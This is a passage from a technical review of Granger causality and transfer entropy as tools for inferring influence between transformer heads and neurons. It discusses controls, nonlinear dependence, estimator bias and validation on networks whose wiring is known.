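$$Z^{l+1} = G_{l+1}(Z^l),$$

where $G_{l+1}$ is the same function for every text. The output of a head $B$ in layer $l+1$ is likewise a fixed function of the stream, $B = g(Z^l)$. Once $Z^l$ is known, there is no uncertainty left in $B$ for an earlier component $A$ to reduce:

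$$\mathrm{Var}(B \mid Z^l) = \mathrm{Var}(B \mid Z^l, A) = 0.$$

When both variances are zero, the usual measure of the link's size is undefined because it is the logarithm of $0/0$, but $A$ adds no information about $B$.

Yet $A$ helped to write the stream. Unrolling the layers gives

$$Z^l = Z^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(a^k + m^k\right),$$

where $Z^0$ is the stream before the first layer, and $a^k$ and $m^k$ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer $k$ at all those positions. The output of $A$ is part of one of these terms. Changing it would change $Z^l$ and could change $B$, however large its effect, without making the conditional test positive. The stream is a relay that carries everything.

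Taking the control from a layer below $A$'s doesn't help if it covers every position, because the control then determines both $A$ and $B$, as the input text does.

Links reappear when the control covers only part of the stream. If it covers only the target's position, $A$ can add information that it brought from earlier tokens, and if it covers only some coordinates, $A$ can add information about the rest. Some of these links will reflect a real influence of $A$ on $B$, but others will come from a common driver that the control missed, or from a collider.

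A link can also reappear because the regression is too simple. The function $g$ that $B$ computes is not linear, so a linear regression on the whole stream leaves some error. If an earlier component already computes something close to $g$, adding its output to the regression may reduce that error. A more flexible model could learn $g$ from the stream and would find no link.

A Granger-causal link therefore depends on the conditioning set and the class of model fitted. Two researchers who choose differently can reach opposite results for the same heads on the same text without either making a mistake.

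### Choosing the controls

The text is the most important shared input, and the researcher knows it exactly. Parra and colleagues treat such inputs as external series, which can affect the recorded components but are not affected by them. Text supplied to a transformer fits this description. The researcher could include each token's position and a reduced version of its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the start of the network. Lower-layer components that feed both the source and the target are also good candidates for controls.

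In one of Parra and colleagues' examples, pupil size and heart rate appeared to influence each other during a breathing exercise. Adding respiration to the model removed that link and produced links from respiration to pupil size and between respiration and heart rate.

Controls from layers below the source can be included at lag zero, and should be if they might affect both source and target at the same token. Heads in the target's own layer should be excluded at lag zero because they may receive the same signal from the source as the target does, and could explain the target's present activation so well that the test misses a real link. Components above the target should also be excluded at lag zero because their activations may already depend on the target's.

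#### Too many components to include

If a researcher represents each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads by one number and uses five lags, a regression on all the heads has 720 lag coefficients, which is manageable with a million tokens. Using all 64 dimensions of each head raises this to 46,080 coefficients for each number predicted.

*Causal information approach to partial conditioning in multivariate data sets* (2011) proposes conditioning on a small set of variables instead, chosen one at a time for how much information they give about the source. Stramaglia and colleagues compare this with choosing the variables that have the strongest pairwise links to the target. With a single control, only the target-based rule correctly recovered a simulated chain of ten series. In an epilepsy recording, the source-based rule came closer to the result of full conditioning. They know of no general rule for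 choosing between the two, so it makes sense to try both. The researcher should select the controls on one set of documents and run the test on another.

#### Block tests

When several heads may carry the same signal, the researcher can test them as a block. The full model adds the past values of all the heads in the block, and the null hypothesis is that the coefficients on these values are all zero. For a block of $g$ heads with $p$ lags each, the F-test's numerator has $gp$ degrees of freedom. A positive result shows that at least one head in the block helps predict the target, but not which one.

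The researcher needs to form the blocks without looking at the test results. They could group heads that predict each other well on separate text, or heads whose output weights write to similar directions in the residual stream.

#### Sparse regression

Sparse regression selects predictors as part of the fit by charging for large coefficients. A version suited to Granger tests keeps or drops all of a component's lags together, by minimising

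$$\sum_t \varepsilon_t^2 + \lambda \sum_j \lVert a_j \rVert,$$

where $a_j$ lists the coefficients for component $j$ at every lag, $\lVert a_j \rVert$ is the length of that list as a vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty removes more components from the model.

Duplicate signals are also a problem for sparse regression. If two heads are exact copies, the penalty is the same whether one head receives all the weight or the two share it. With near copies, a small change in the sample can determine which one the regression keeps, so a dropped component may be as important as the one that stays. An L2 penalty splits the weight evenly between exact copies but does not remove either.

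If a researcher uses sparse regression to select controls, ordinary p-values calculated on the same data are invalid. A sparse regression that predicts only the target can also drop a common driver whose signal the source already carries. It is safer to run one sparse regression to predict the target and another to predict the source's past, and to keep every control that either one selects. The researcher can then run the ordinary F-test on new documents, including those controls in both the model with the source's past and the model without it.

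### Reporting a conditional result

Researchers should report the link's size with and without the controls, because neither number is enough alone. In the examples above, which the table uses, the ordinary test gives similar sizes for real and false influences, and the conditional size is zero in three quite different systems.

| System | Size without control | Size with control | Does the source influence the target? |
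|---|---|---|---|
| Common driver | 1.02 | 0 | No |
| Relay | 1.10 | 0 | Yes, through the control |
| Exact duplicates | 1.61 | 0 | Yes |
| Control is a collider | 0 | 1.10 | No |

If a link disappears when the researcher adds a control, a joint test of source and control doesn't show why, because the result is positive whether the control is a common driver, a relay or a duplicate. The order of the layers can rule out some explanations. For example, a component in an earlier layer than the source cannot relay the source's output within the same pass. It also helps to report how much of the variance in the source's past the controls explain, because a high figure means that little independent variation in the source was left to test.

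Testing the reverse direction is a further check. With supplied text, a higher layer cannot influence a lower one, so a link in that direction means the controls have missed some shared information. Mechanistic Validity and Parra and colleagues both treat two-way links as a sign of a common cause, although in a recurrent network they can also come from real feedback. Even without a reverse link, the forward link may still come from a common cause, as the common-driver example shows.

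The report should list every control with its layer, its lags and any reduction in its dimensions, and show whether the link remains after reasonable changes to that list. Parra and colleagues did this kind of check on American data about unions and strikes. They had expected strikes to raise union membership in later years, but their main analysis suggested that unemployment affected membership and that membership affected the number of strikes. When they varied the number of lags and the strength of the penalty, only the link from the number of strikes to the number of workers on strike remained.

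## Testing for dependence that is not linear

All the regressions so far predict the target from a weighted sum, so they can miss a source that affects the target nonlinearly. Suppose the target responds to the size of the source's activation but not its sign, and the source's values are distributed symmetrically around zero. The best linear coefficient is zero, and the F-test will not detect the link, however long the recording. Neural networks apply nonlinear functions at almost every layer, so researchers also need tests that do not assume linearity.

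### Transfer entropy

The best-known alternative is transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. It replaces error variance with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome known in advance has an entropy of zero. Transfer entropy is the amount by which the source's past reduces uncertainty about the target's next value, for an observer who already knows the target's own past:

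$$T_{x \to y} = H(y_t \mid y^-) - H(y_t \mid y^-, x^-).$$

Here $y^-$ and $x^-$ are the past values of the target and the source. This quantity equals the conditional mutual information $I(y_t; x^- \mid y^-)$. It is zero only if the source's past does not change the probabilities of the target's next value, so it follows Granger's 1980 definition more closely than a regression does. To control for a third component, the researcher adds its past to both terms.

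If the variables are jointly Gaussian, transfer entropy is half the log-ratio size of the Granger-causal link, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$H = \tfrac12 \ln \sigma^2 + \tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e).$$

For jointly Gaussian variables, the best predictor is linear, and the spread of its errors is the same whatever the past values were. The uncertainty left after conditioning therefore depends only on the regression's residual variance. The constant cancels when one entropy is subtracted from the other:

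$$T_{x \to y} = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_f^2} = \tfrac12 F_{x \to y}.$$

The link in the two-unit example has a size of 0.184, so its transfer entropy is half that, 0.092 in natural units (nats). This equals 0.133 bits with base-2 logarithms, which *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses. This relation also holds with controls and for vectors, with determinants in place of variances.

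Barrett and colleagues conclude that nonlinear versions of the Granger test add nothing when the data are Gaussian, because a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process must be linear. But many activations are far from Gaussian, such as those of a learned feature that is off at most tokens.

With such data, Granger causality and transfer entropy can disagree in either direction. Barnett and colleagues cite a result that nonzero Granger causality generally implies nonzero transfer entropy, but this can fail when Granger causality is estimated with linear regression. For example, the target may depend on the square of its own last value, and the source may carry that square. The restricted model, which uses only the target's past, cannot compute the square, so adding the source improves the prediction. The transfer entropy is still zero, because the target's last value already determines its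 square.

### The exclusive-or example

Let $x$ and $z$ be independent fair bits, and let the target's next bit be 1 exactly when they differ:

$$y_t = x_{t-1} \oplus z_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for "exclusive or", so $y = x \oplus z$ is 1 when exactly one of $x$ and $z$ is 1. Since $z$ is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, $y$ is 1 half the time whether $x$ is 0 or 1. Knowing $x$ alone therefore doesn't help predict $y$, and the same is true of $z$.

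A linear model that includes both $x$ and $z$ does no better. The covariance of $y$ with each source is zero and the sources are independent, so least squares sets both coefficients to zero and the model predicts 0.5 at every step. But $x$ and $z$ together determine $y$. Once $z$ is known, learning $x$ removes the full bit of uncertainty about $y$, so the transfer entropy from $x$ to $y$ conditional on $z$ is one bit.

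The table compares this rule with two simpler ones. The percentages are the share of error variance that $x$ removes in a linear regression.

| Rule for $y$ | Linear, $x$ alone | Linear, given $z$ | Transfer entropy, $x$ alone | Transfer entropy, given $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies $x$ | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1 if both are 1 ("and") | 33% | 50% | 0.31 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 1 if they differ ("exclusive or") | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

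When a target is the exclusive-or of two sources, detecting its dependence on one source requires both replacing the linear F-test with transfer entropy and controlling for the other source. The F-test can detect dependence under the "and" rule, although that rule is also nonlinear.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use the exclusive-or to argue that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information. The conditional transfer entropy to $y$ is one bit from $x$ and one bit from $z$, but $y$ contains only one bit in total. That bit depends on $x$ and $z$ together and cannot be assigned to either one. James et al. explain that conditioning on $z$ removes information that $x$ and $z$ share about $y$, but adds information available only from the two together. They still accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty.

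In their other example, the target's own past replaces $z$, so $y_t = x_{t-1} \oplus y_{t-1}$. A unit that is on inside quotations and off outside them works this way, since each quotation mark flips it. If $x$ is a fair bit, a linear test again detects no dependence, but ordinary transfer entropy is one bit because it always conditions on the target's past. Transfer entropy attributes the whole bit to $x$, even though the unit's previous state matters just as much.

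The linear test misses $x$ completely only if $z$ takes its two values equally often. If $z$ is 1 only 40% of the time, $x$ alone removes 4% of the error variance in $y$, and an F-test on 1,000 steps will almost certainly detect the dependence. The test would still greatly understate its strength, because $x$ and $z$ together leave no error.

### Transfer entropy in evolved digital brains

*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2020) tested how often such logic causes errors in networks that perform a task. Each network had 16 binary neurons connected by two-input logic gates. An evolutionary algorithm selected the gates and wiring over 10,000 generations, with 100 separate populations for each task.

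In the motion task, a brain received signals from two neighbouring light receptors at two successive moments and had to report movement in one direction, movement in the other, or no movement. In the sound task, it had to identify which of five directions a sound came from, using the delay between the sound's arrival at each of two ears. Evolution produced 98 brains that performed the motion task perfectly and 71 that performed the sound task perfectly.

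To determine which neurons influenced which, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami started with the wiring of each gate. They then computed every neuron's next state from each of the $2^{16}$ possible brain states and removed the connections that never affected the result. They call the resulting map of influences an approximation to the truth.

They recorded each brain on every possible input and calculated the transfer entropy between every pair of neurons, using one step of history. They counted any value above zero as a detected influence.

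| | Motion | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences detected | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Real influences missed | 26.9% | 21.3% |
| Unconnected pairs reported as influences | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Correct detections per brain | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False detections per brain | 19.0 | 45.1 |

Only about 26% of the reported influences were real in the motion task and about 18% in the sound task. The false-positive rates look much better only because most pairs of neurons have no connection.

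Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the missed influences to gates that hide information, such as the exclusive-or. Using only the gates whose removal harmed performance, they estimated that pairwise transfer entropy would correctly assign 3.31 bits per brain for motion and miss or misassign 1.33 bits. For sound, the estimates were 3.95 and 2.39 bits. These figures assume that each gate's inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is not generally true inside a working brain.

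Some of the false links ran backwards, from a neuron to one that influenced it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami suggest that repeating signals caused accidental correlations. Shared inputs may have caused other false links, because the pairwise measure did not control for the rest of the brain.

The recordings were also very short. Each motion brain yielded 64 snapshots from 16 trials, and each sound brain 20 snapshots from five trials, which leaves 48 and 15 steps from one snapshot to the next. With so few steps, two unconnected neurons will often appear at least slightly dependent. Repeating the trials would not help, because a deterministic brain produces the same recording each time. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating every nonzero transfer entropy as a link, but weaker evidence about how a test with a proper threshold would perform on a large network with varied inputs.

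### Regressions and networks that allow nonlinear dependence

The simplest alternative keeps the F-test and adds products of activations to the regression. For the exclusive-or,

$$y_t = x_{t-1} + z_{t-1} - 2\,x_{t-1}z_{t-1},$$

so a model with the product term predicts $y$ perfectly. The restricted model contains $z$, the full model adds both $x$ and the product, and the null hypothesis is that the two added coefficients are zero. Squares of activations can similarly detect a target that responds to a source's size but not its sign.

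Including every product adds many terms to the regression. The earlier five-lag regression on all of GPT-2 small's heads has 720 predictors, which form 258,840 products of two different predictors. Even with all of these, the regression would miss a rule that depends on three bits at once, such as whether an odd number of them are 1. Products are therefore most useful when the researcher already suspects that two particular components work together.

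A neural network can learn such combinations without a list of products. In *Neural Granger Causality*, Tank and colleagues (2018) train a separate network to predict each target from the pasts of all the series. A penalty pushes all of a source's first-layer weights to zero together, so the method keeps or drops each source as a whole, as in sparse regression. If all these weights reach zero, the method reports no link from that source to the target. A second version penalises longer lags more heavily, so it also selects the lag order.

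Training one network per target takes much less computation than training one per pair. For GPT-2 small, it would take 144 networks instead of at least 9,504. But the weights are harder to interpret than regression coefficients. If all the weights on a source are zero, that source cannot affect the network's output. A source with nonzero weights may also have no effect, because its contributions can cancel in later layers.

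Some methods also require a cutoff below which a weight counts as zero. *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (2025) avoids the cutoff by training some weights to exactly zero, but the researcher still has to choose how strongly to favour sparsity.

This selection provides no p-value. A more direct check is to train two networks, one with the source's past and one without it, and compare their errors on held-out documents. If both networks predict probabilities, the difference in their average log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome) estimates the transfer entropy. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well both networks are trained. If the network without the source's past trains poorly, the source will seem more useful than it is.

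### Selection by conditional mutual information

Another approach searches for a small set of sources that together explain the target. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (Sun, Taylor and Bollt, 2014) presents one version, called optimal causation entropy (oCSE). Causation entropy is the conditional mutual information between the sources' past and the target's future, with any chosen set of components as controls.

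The search starts with an empty set. At each step, it adds the component whose past gives the most information about the target's next value, given the components already in the set. It stops when a permutation test finds no significant improvement. A second pass removes any component that adds no information beyond the others. The search can leave out the target's own past, which a Granger test always includes.

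Sun and colleagues compared oCSE with fully conditioned Granger causality on simulated networks with an average of ten connections per node. With 200 time steps, the Granger test became extremely inaccurate as the number of nodes approached 200, while oCSE's errors stayed near zero. The simulated systems were linear and Gaussian, so entropy had no advantage over error variance, and the improvement came from conditioning on fewer nodes at a time.

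How much data oCSE needed depended on the number of connections per node and the strength of the dynamics, and hardly at all on the size of the network. This is encouraging for large, sparsely connected networks. It may help less with a transformer, where an attention head reads from a residual stream that every lower component writes to.

The search also fails when $y$ is the exclusive-or of $x$ and $z$. Neither variable alone provides any information about $y$, so the search stops at the first step with an empty set, even though the two together determine $y$. Sun and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, arguing that they are rare and disappear when the probabilities change slightly.

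#### The catalogue's script

Mechanistic Validity pairs its Granger entry with a script called `07_ocse.py`. The site expands OCSE as both "observational Causal Structure Evaluation" and "Observational Circuit Structure Evaluation". The established name is optimal causation entropy. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) uses that name, as does *CausationEntropy*, in which Slote, Fish and Bollt (2026) describe their software for the method. The site does not cite Sun and colleagues, so the script may not follow their algorithm.

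According to the site, the script keeps links that appear in more than a set fraction of its random resamples, whereas Sun and colleagues use a permutation test at each step. Resampling can remove links that depend on a few unusual prompts, but a false link caused by a common driver will appear in nearly every resample.

The site's example command uses 40 prompts. If each prompt supplies one value per component, 40 values are too few for a linear regression on even the 48 heads in GPT-2 small's first four layers. The site suggests comparing the script's links with a circuit found by intervention. This would be a useful test, but the site reports no results from it.

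### Estimating entropy from activations

Calculating transfer entropy requires estimating probabilities, which becomes difficult as the number of dimensions grows. The simplest method sorts each activation into bins and counts how often each combination occurs. With ten bins and one lag each of source and target, there are 1,000 combinations. With five lags of each, there are 100 billion, so even a million tokens would leave nearly all of them unobserved.

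Sparse counts make the estimate too large. If a particular history occurs only once in the data, it seems to predict the next value perfectly. For an unconnected pair with one lag, ten equally filled bins and 10,000 steps, the average estimate is about 0.06 bits, compared with 0.13 bits for the real link in the two-unit example. Coarse bins reduce this bias, but they also discard some information about the target's own past. The source's past may then seem to help predict the target only because it supplies that missing information.

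Other estimators use the distances between nearby data points or fit a smooth distribution. Slote and colleagues' software offers both kinds, along with a Gaussian estimator and one for count data. The Gaussian estimator is the easiest to use with many dimensions, but it measures only linear dependence, so it does not prevent the failures described above.

A linear Granger measure can be tested against a known distribution, but Barnett and colleagues point out that transfer entropy has no general equivalent. Researchers therefore usually rely on shuffling, which for text again means shuffling whole documents.

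#### Deterministic activations

The fixed calculations inside a network cause a further problem. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) consider a target that is an exact function of its own past and the source's past. If the values are continuous and the target's own past leaves a continuous range of outcomes possible, the transfer entropy is infinite. The Gaussian formula shows why, because it divides by the full model's error variance, which is zero in this case. If the target's own past already determines the outcome, the transfer entropy is zero.

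An infinite transfer entropy does not show how strong the dependence is. Bian and Bollt compare two rules for combining a source and a target, both numbers between 0 and 1. The first rule adds them and keeps the fractional part. The second multiplies the sum by 100 before keeping the fractional part. Transfer entropy is infinite for both rules, but knowing the inputs to two decimal places allows a fairly precise prediction under the first and none under the second.

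Adding a little noise makes the value finite but doesn't solve the problem. For a simple family of such rules that multiply a single input by a whole number, Bian and Bollt prove that the mutual information is $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the noise. The value therefore depends only on how much noise the researcher added. With noise of 0.01, it is 4.6 nats for every rule in the family.

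Bian and Bollt propose sorting the values into bins of equal width instead. If the rule multiplies a uniformly distributed input by $d$ and keeps the fractional part, bins of width $\Delta$ give

$$\ln(1/\Delta) - \ln d.$$

With 300 bins, this is 5.0 nats for $d = 2$ and 3.4 nats for $d = 10$, so the result reflects how much detail the rule destroys. But it also depends on the bin width, so only results that use the same bins can be compared. The more general formula is a conjecture, supported by numerical examples.

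In a transformer, a pairwise test between two heads often gives a finite value, because the components left out of the test act like noise. Adding controls removes some of this noise, and once the controls and the source together determine the target, the theoretical value for continuous activations is either zero or infinite. A computer stores activations with limited precision, so the actual value is finite but depends partly on rounding.

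### Transfer entropy in convolutional networks

Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), in *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, used transfer entropy to adjust the training of convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. They converted neurons' outputs to on or off and calculated transfer entropy between pairs of neurons in the last two layers. After each update, they multiplied the weights by a matrix that generally shrinks them more where transfer entropy is higher. They report that training took fewer passes through the data, although each pass took longer.

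In *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024), the same researchers found that transfer entropy between neighbouring layers fell as training progressed. They interpret this as a sign that the network compresses its input by discarding irrelevant detail, but warn that transfer entropy is not a definitive test for causality.

Neither use is good evidence about mechanism, mainly because each time step in the series is a new training image, and the images are in random order. The formula measures whether one neuron's response to an image helps predict another neuron's response to the next image. But in a network of this kind, the response to one image does not affect the response to the next. One layer influences another while the network processes a single image, at lag zero, which the formula leaves out.

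One image can affect the next only through the weights, which change during training. A positive transfer entropy may therefore reflect gradual changes in both neurons as the weights change, or the upward bias of estimates from short series. In one of the visualisation experiments, the researchers calculated transfer entropy from windows of just 20 training examples.

Faster training would not be conclusive either, since shrinking the weights can help a network learn for reasons unrelated to information transfer. A useful control would shuffle the transfer entropy values among the pairs of neurons and train again. If training were still faster, the improvement could not depend on which value belonged to which pair.

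## Testing the method on networks whose wiring is known

Researchers can check how well Granger links match real connections by running the test on a network whose connections they already know. Most such studies use simulations, and one uses a small circuit of crab neurons that biologists had mapped by other means. All of these networks are recurrent, and none is a transformer.

### Evolved controllers and a simulated hippocampus

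An early test used Seth's evolved networks, which steered a simulated head and eye to keep a target in view. In *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*, he fitted a joint model with four lags to 32 series, giving 128 lag coefficients for each predicted series and 992 possible links between different series. The model explained about 90% of the variance on average, and its residuals passed a check for correlation over time. This good fit is not evidence for any particular link, because a unit's own past may provide most of the prediction.

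Networks that supported rich, adaptive behaviour had a higher density of links and a stronger overall influence from sensory inputs to motor outputs than networks with simpler behaviour. The two kinds of network also differed in which units mainly influenced others and which mainly received influence. A map of these links differs from a wiring diagram because a connection produces a link only if its signal varies during the recording. The same wiring can therefore produce different links in different environments.

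*Causal networks in simulated neural systems* (Seth, 2007) reviews this work and treats experiments that remove units as a way to validate the maps. Removing a unit is a better check than a good fit because it is an intervention. But it cuts all of the unit's connections at once, so a map that correctly predicts the damage has identified an important unit, though some of that unit's individual links may still be false.

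The same review covers Darwin X, whose simulated hippocampus and surrounding cortex learned a navigation task in a real environment. Seth and Edelman found that its causal cores, those that mattered for a particular output, were small compared with the full set of interactions and became smaller as the device learned. The recordings lasted between 450 and 4,994 steps, and splitting each one in half gave qualitatively the same results. *Spatial navigation and causal analysis in a brain-based device* used causal time-series analysis to distinguish several pathways through a simulated hippocampus.

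Seth and Edelman's approach requires extensive knowledge of the connections from the start, so the Darwin X analysis did not test whether Granger causality can discover unknown wiring.

### A network that chooses between left and right

Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, tried to recover the wiring of a simulated decision network from its activity. The network has six units. Two sensorimotor units receive evidence for "left" and "right" and compete until one's activity crosses a threshold. An inhibitory unit and a unit that represents uncertainty then briefly become active, and two motor units compete to produce the movement. The units are nonlinear and noisy, and the network can settle into more than one stable state.

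Asadpour and Wong-Lin ran 2,000 trials at each difficulty level, which ranged from identical inputs to a 100% difference between them. The correct answer was always "right". They separated correct trials from errors and aligned the recordings to either the start of the stimulus or the decision.

They fitted models in short sliding windows, each overlapping the next by 90%, because activity changes quickly during a trial and a single regression over the whole trial would violate the stationarity assumption. Windows shorter than 75 ms contained too little data to fit the model, and the longest they tried was 400 ms. In each window, they chose the lag order by AIC and ran conditional Granger tests between the active units, using F-tests at the 5% level with a false discovery rate correction.

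The hard trials, in which the inputs differed by less than 4%, were the most informative. In a 100 ms window starting 420 ms after the stimulus, Granger causality between the inhibitory and uncertainty units was below 0.5 on correct trials and about 1.9 on incorrect ones. This means the source unit's past activity reduced the variance of the prediction error by less than 40% on correct trials and by about 85% on incorrect ones.

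In the same window, the analysis found links from these two units to both sensorimotor units. The links to each sensorimotor unit were stronger on trials where that unit lost, which were correct trials for the left unit and errors for the right. The analysis found none of these connections with easier trials or longer windows.

Aligning the trials to the decision revealed links to the motor units and between them. Some appeared with only one outcome. For example, the link from the right sensorimotor unit to the right motor unit appeared on correct trials, when the network chose right, but not on error trials.

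No single analysis recovered the whole network. Asadpour and Wong-Lin recovered most of the original connections by combining the links from correct and error trials and from both alignments. The combined map also contained false links, most of which were indirect influences that looked direct. It missed some real connections, which they attribute to low activity in the units involved.

A conditional test should remove an indirect link if it controls for the relay, but Asadpour and Wong-Lin made two choices that could have weakened that control. They left inactive units out of the tests, and they smoothed every recording with a 50 ms moving average, which blurs the order in which a signal passes along a chain. Sorting trials by outcome may have created other false links. The outcome depends on which sensorimotor unit crosses the threshold first, so selecting only correct trials has an effect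 similar to controlling for a collider.

The result is encouraging for a nonlinear network, but the method's accuracy is hard to judge because the study compares two wiring diagrams by eye. It doesn't report the share of real connections recovered or the share of inferred links that were false. The final map also combines several analyses, so it includes the false links from each of them. Because the researchers knew the wiring, they could see which windows and difficulty levels worked best. Someone studying an unmapped network would have to choose these settings without that knowledge. Asadpour and Wong-Lin recommend the method for initial exploration, and note that they did not test it on standard deep networks, which have no dynamics of their own.

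### Shared input and saturated units

In *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026) varied one condition at a time, which makes it easier to see why links appear or disappear. They used neural mass models, which represent a whole brain region by the average activity of a few populations of neurons. Each region had its own rhythm in the theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha, beta or gamma (above about 30) band. They set the connections between regions, simulated ten seconds of activity at 100 samples per second, and fitted models with 15 lags.

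In one experiment, an alpha region sent the same signal to a theta region and a beta region, which were not connected to each other. Pelle and colleagues increased the strength of both connections from 20 to 120, in the model's units, and ran 20 trials. The table shows which links were significant at the 5% level.

| Strength | Pairwise test | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Misses alpha → theta | Misses alpha → theta |
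| 40 to 60 | Both real links, and a false one from theta to beta | Both real links only |
| 80 | Adds a false link from theta to alpha | Both real links only |
| 100 to 120 | Adds a false link from beta to theta | Both real links, and false ones from theta to beta and theta to alpha |

The pairwise test did not give the correct map at any strength. It switched directly from missing a real link to reporting a false one. The conditional test was correct at strengths from 40 to 80 but failed when the shared input was very strong, even though it controlled for the region that supplied that input.

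A likely reason is that the control was linear even though the network was nonlinear. Pelle and colleagues recorded each region's average membrane potential, but a region's output is its firing rate, which the model calculates from the potential with an S-shaped function. A weighted sum of past potentials cannot fully reproduce that output. When the input is strong, the missing part may be large enough for the theta region's activity to help predict the beta region's.

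They also tested seven regions at once, with 42 possible links. With a correction for the false discovery rate, the conditional test found the real excitatory links in nearly all of the 20 simulations, along with occasional false ones. A Bonferroni correction removed more of the false links but also some real ones. The pairwise test produced many false links even after correction.

Another experiment may explain why the decision network's less active units seemed unconnected. Pelle and colleagues connected two regions in both directions at a fixed strength of 80 and gradually increased the external input to one of them. At low input, the measured link from that region was weak because the region was almost silent. The measured link grew with the input, then abruptly fell to zero when the region saturated, meaning that its firing rate was close to its maximum and hardly changed.

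The input could also change the apparent strength of the connection running the other way. In the pair of alpha and beta regions, raising alpha's input to about 2,000 caused a sudden increase in the apparent strength of the connection from beta to alpha. A researcher comparing two recordings of this network could easily conclude that the connection had become stronger.

### When a regular rhythm defeats the test

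Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, recorded the pyloric circuit of the crab *Cancer borealis*, which controls rhythmic movements of the stomach. The test failed even though every neuron in the circuit was active. Three types of neuron fire in a fixed order: the pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, then the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, then the pyloric (PY) neurons. The simplified wiring has five connections, all inhibitory. PD and LP inhibit each other, as do LP and PY. PD also inhibits PY, but PY has no connection to PD.

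They analysed 3 to 10 seconds of activity from each of four crabs. They converted the spikes to smooth firing rates and included 400 ms of past activity, about 40% of a cycle. Because there were six possible links, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.008.

In all four crabs, the test reported links from PD to LP, from LP to PY, and from PY to PD. The first two match real connections, but there is no connection from PY to PD. The three reported links form a circle that follows the order of firing.

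For example, suppose unit $y$ fires once every ten steps, unit $x$ always fires three steps before it, and neither affects the other. With four lags, $y$'s own past contains no spikes just before it fires, so the restricted model cannot predict exactly when the next spike is due. Its error variance is 0.083, compared with a total variance of 0.09. Adding $x$'s past reduces the error to zero, since $y$ fires exactly when $x$ fired three steps earlier, and this produces a very strong false link from $x$ to $y$.

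Including more lags doesn't solve the problem. With ten lags, $y$'s past includes its previous spike, which predicts the next one perfectly. No source can then improve the prediction, so the test would also miss any real influence. Kispersky and colleagues kept their lags shorter than a full cycle for this reason.

They then simulated three simpler neurons with the same wiring, but injected noise so that each fired irregularly. The test no longer found the false link (p = 0.33). Four of the five real connections were significant, and the fifth, corresponding to the one from PD to PY, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). In a second simulated network, where each neuron inhibited the next in a circle, the test found all three connections.

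This comparison changed the type of neuron as well as the rhythm. A better comparison comes from 84 simulations of the pyloric circuit itself, none of which had a connection from PY to PD. The false link averaged 0.22 in the 29 simulations with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the 55 with abnormal firing. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.004 suggests. The 84 simulations came from only 12 networks, each run at seven temperatures, and the significance test apparently treated them as independent.

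Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) gave a broader explanation in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, a commentary on the study. Brain circuits often contain redundant neurons, so they can produce the same pattern after losing a cell or a connection. Srinivasan and Stevens argue that a method that infers wiring from the pattern will therefore report connections that the circuit does not have. Redundancy may well make the problem worse, but the example of $x$ and $y$ shows that a regular rhythm is enough to cause it.

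#### Spiking networks in which the test succeeded

In *Granger Causality Network Reconstruction of Conductance-Based Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Systems*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2014) had much better results with simulated spiking neurons. Each neuron accumulates input until its voltage reaches a threshold, then fires and resets. The team applied the test to the voltages in networks of two, three and 100 neurons, all driven by random incoming spikes.

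In the two small networks, the links matched the wiring across a wide range of input rates and strengths. In the network of 100, which has 9,900 possible links, they matched it with very high accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues ranked these links by size, they saw a clear gap between the large ones and the small ones. Placing the threshold in that gap recovered the wiring exactly. They could also reconstruct networks from spike times alone.

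The gap would be useful with an unmapped network, because a researcher can look for it without knowing the wiring. However, the simulation used the same coupling strength for every connection, which makes a clean separation more likely. If some connections were much weaker than others, their links could fill the gap.

Surprisingly, the test still worked in the spiking simulations when the neurons fired almost periodically, so the regularity of the crab's rhythm can't fully explain why the test failed there. In the simulations, random input continually caused small variations in each neuron's voltage. A variation that begins in one neuron can help predict a second neuron only if something carries it there. The crab's false link arose instead because the neurons burst in a repeating order, so PY's bursts help predict when PD will burst even without a connection from PY to PD.

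The two studies also differed in other ways. Zhou and colleagues used simple model neurons and long recordings, and voltages directly reflect the effect of each incoming spike. The crab neurons have more complex membranes, and their shortest recordings covered only a few cycles. The contrast between the studies is good evidence that the source of variation matters, but it does not isolate its effect.

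### The size of a link and the strength of a connection

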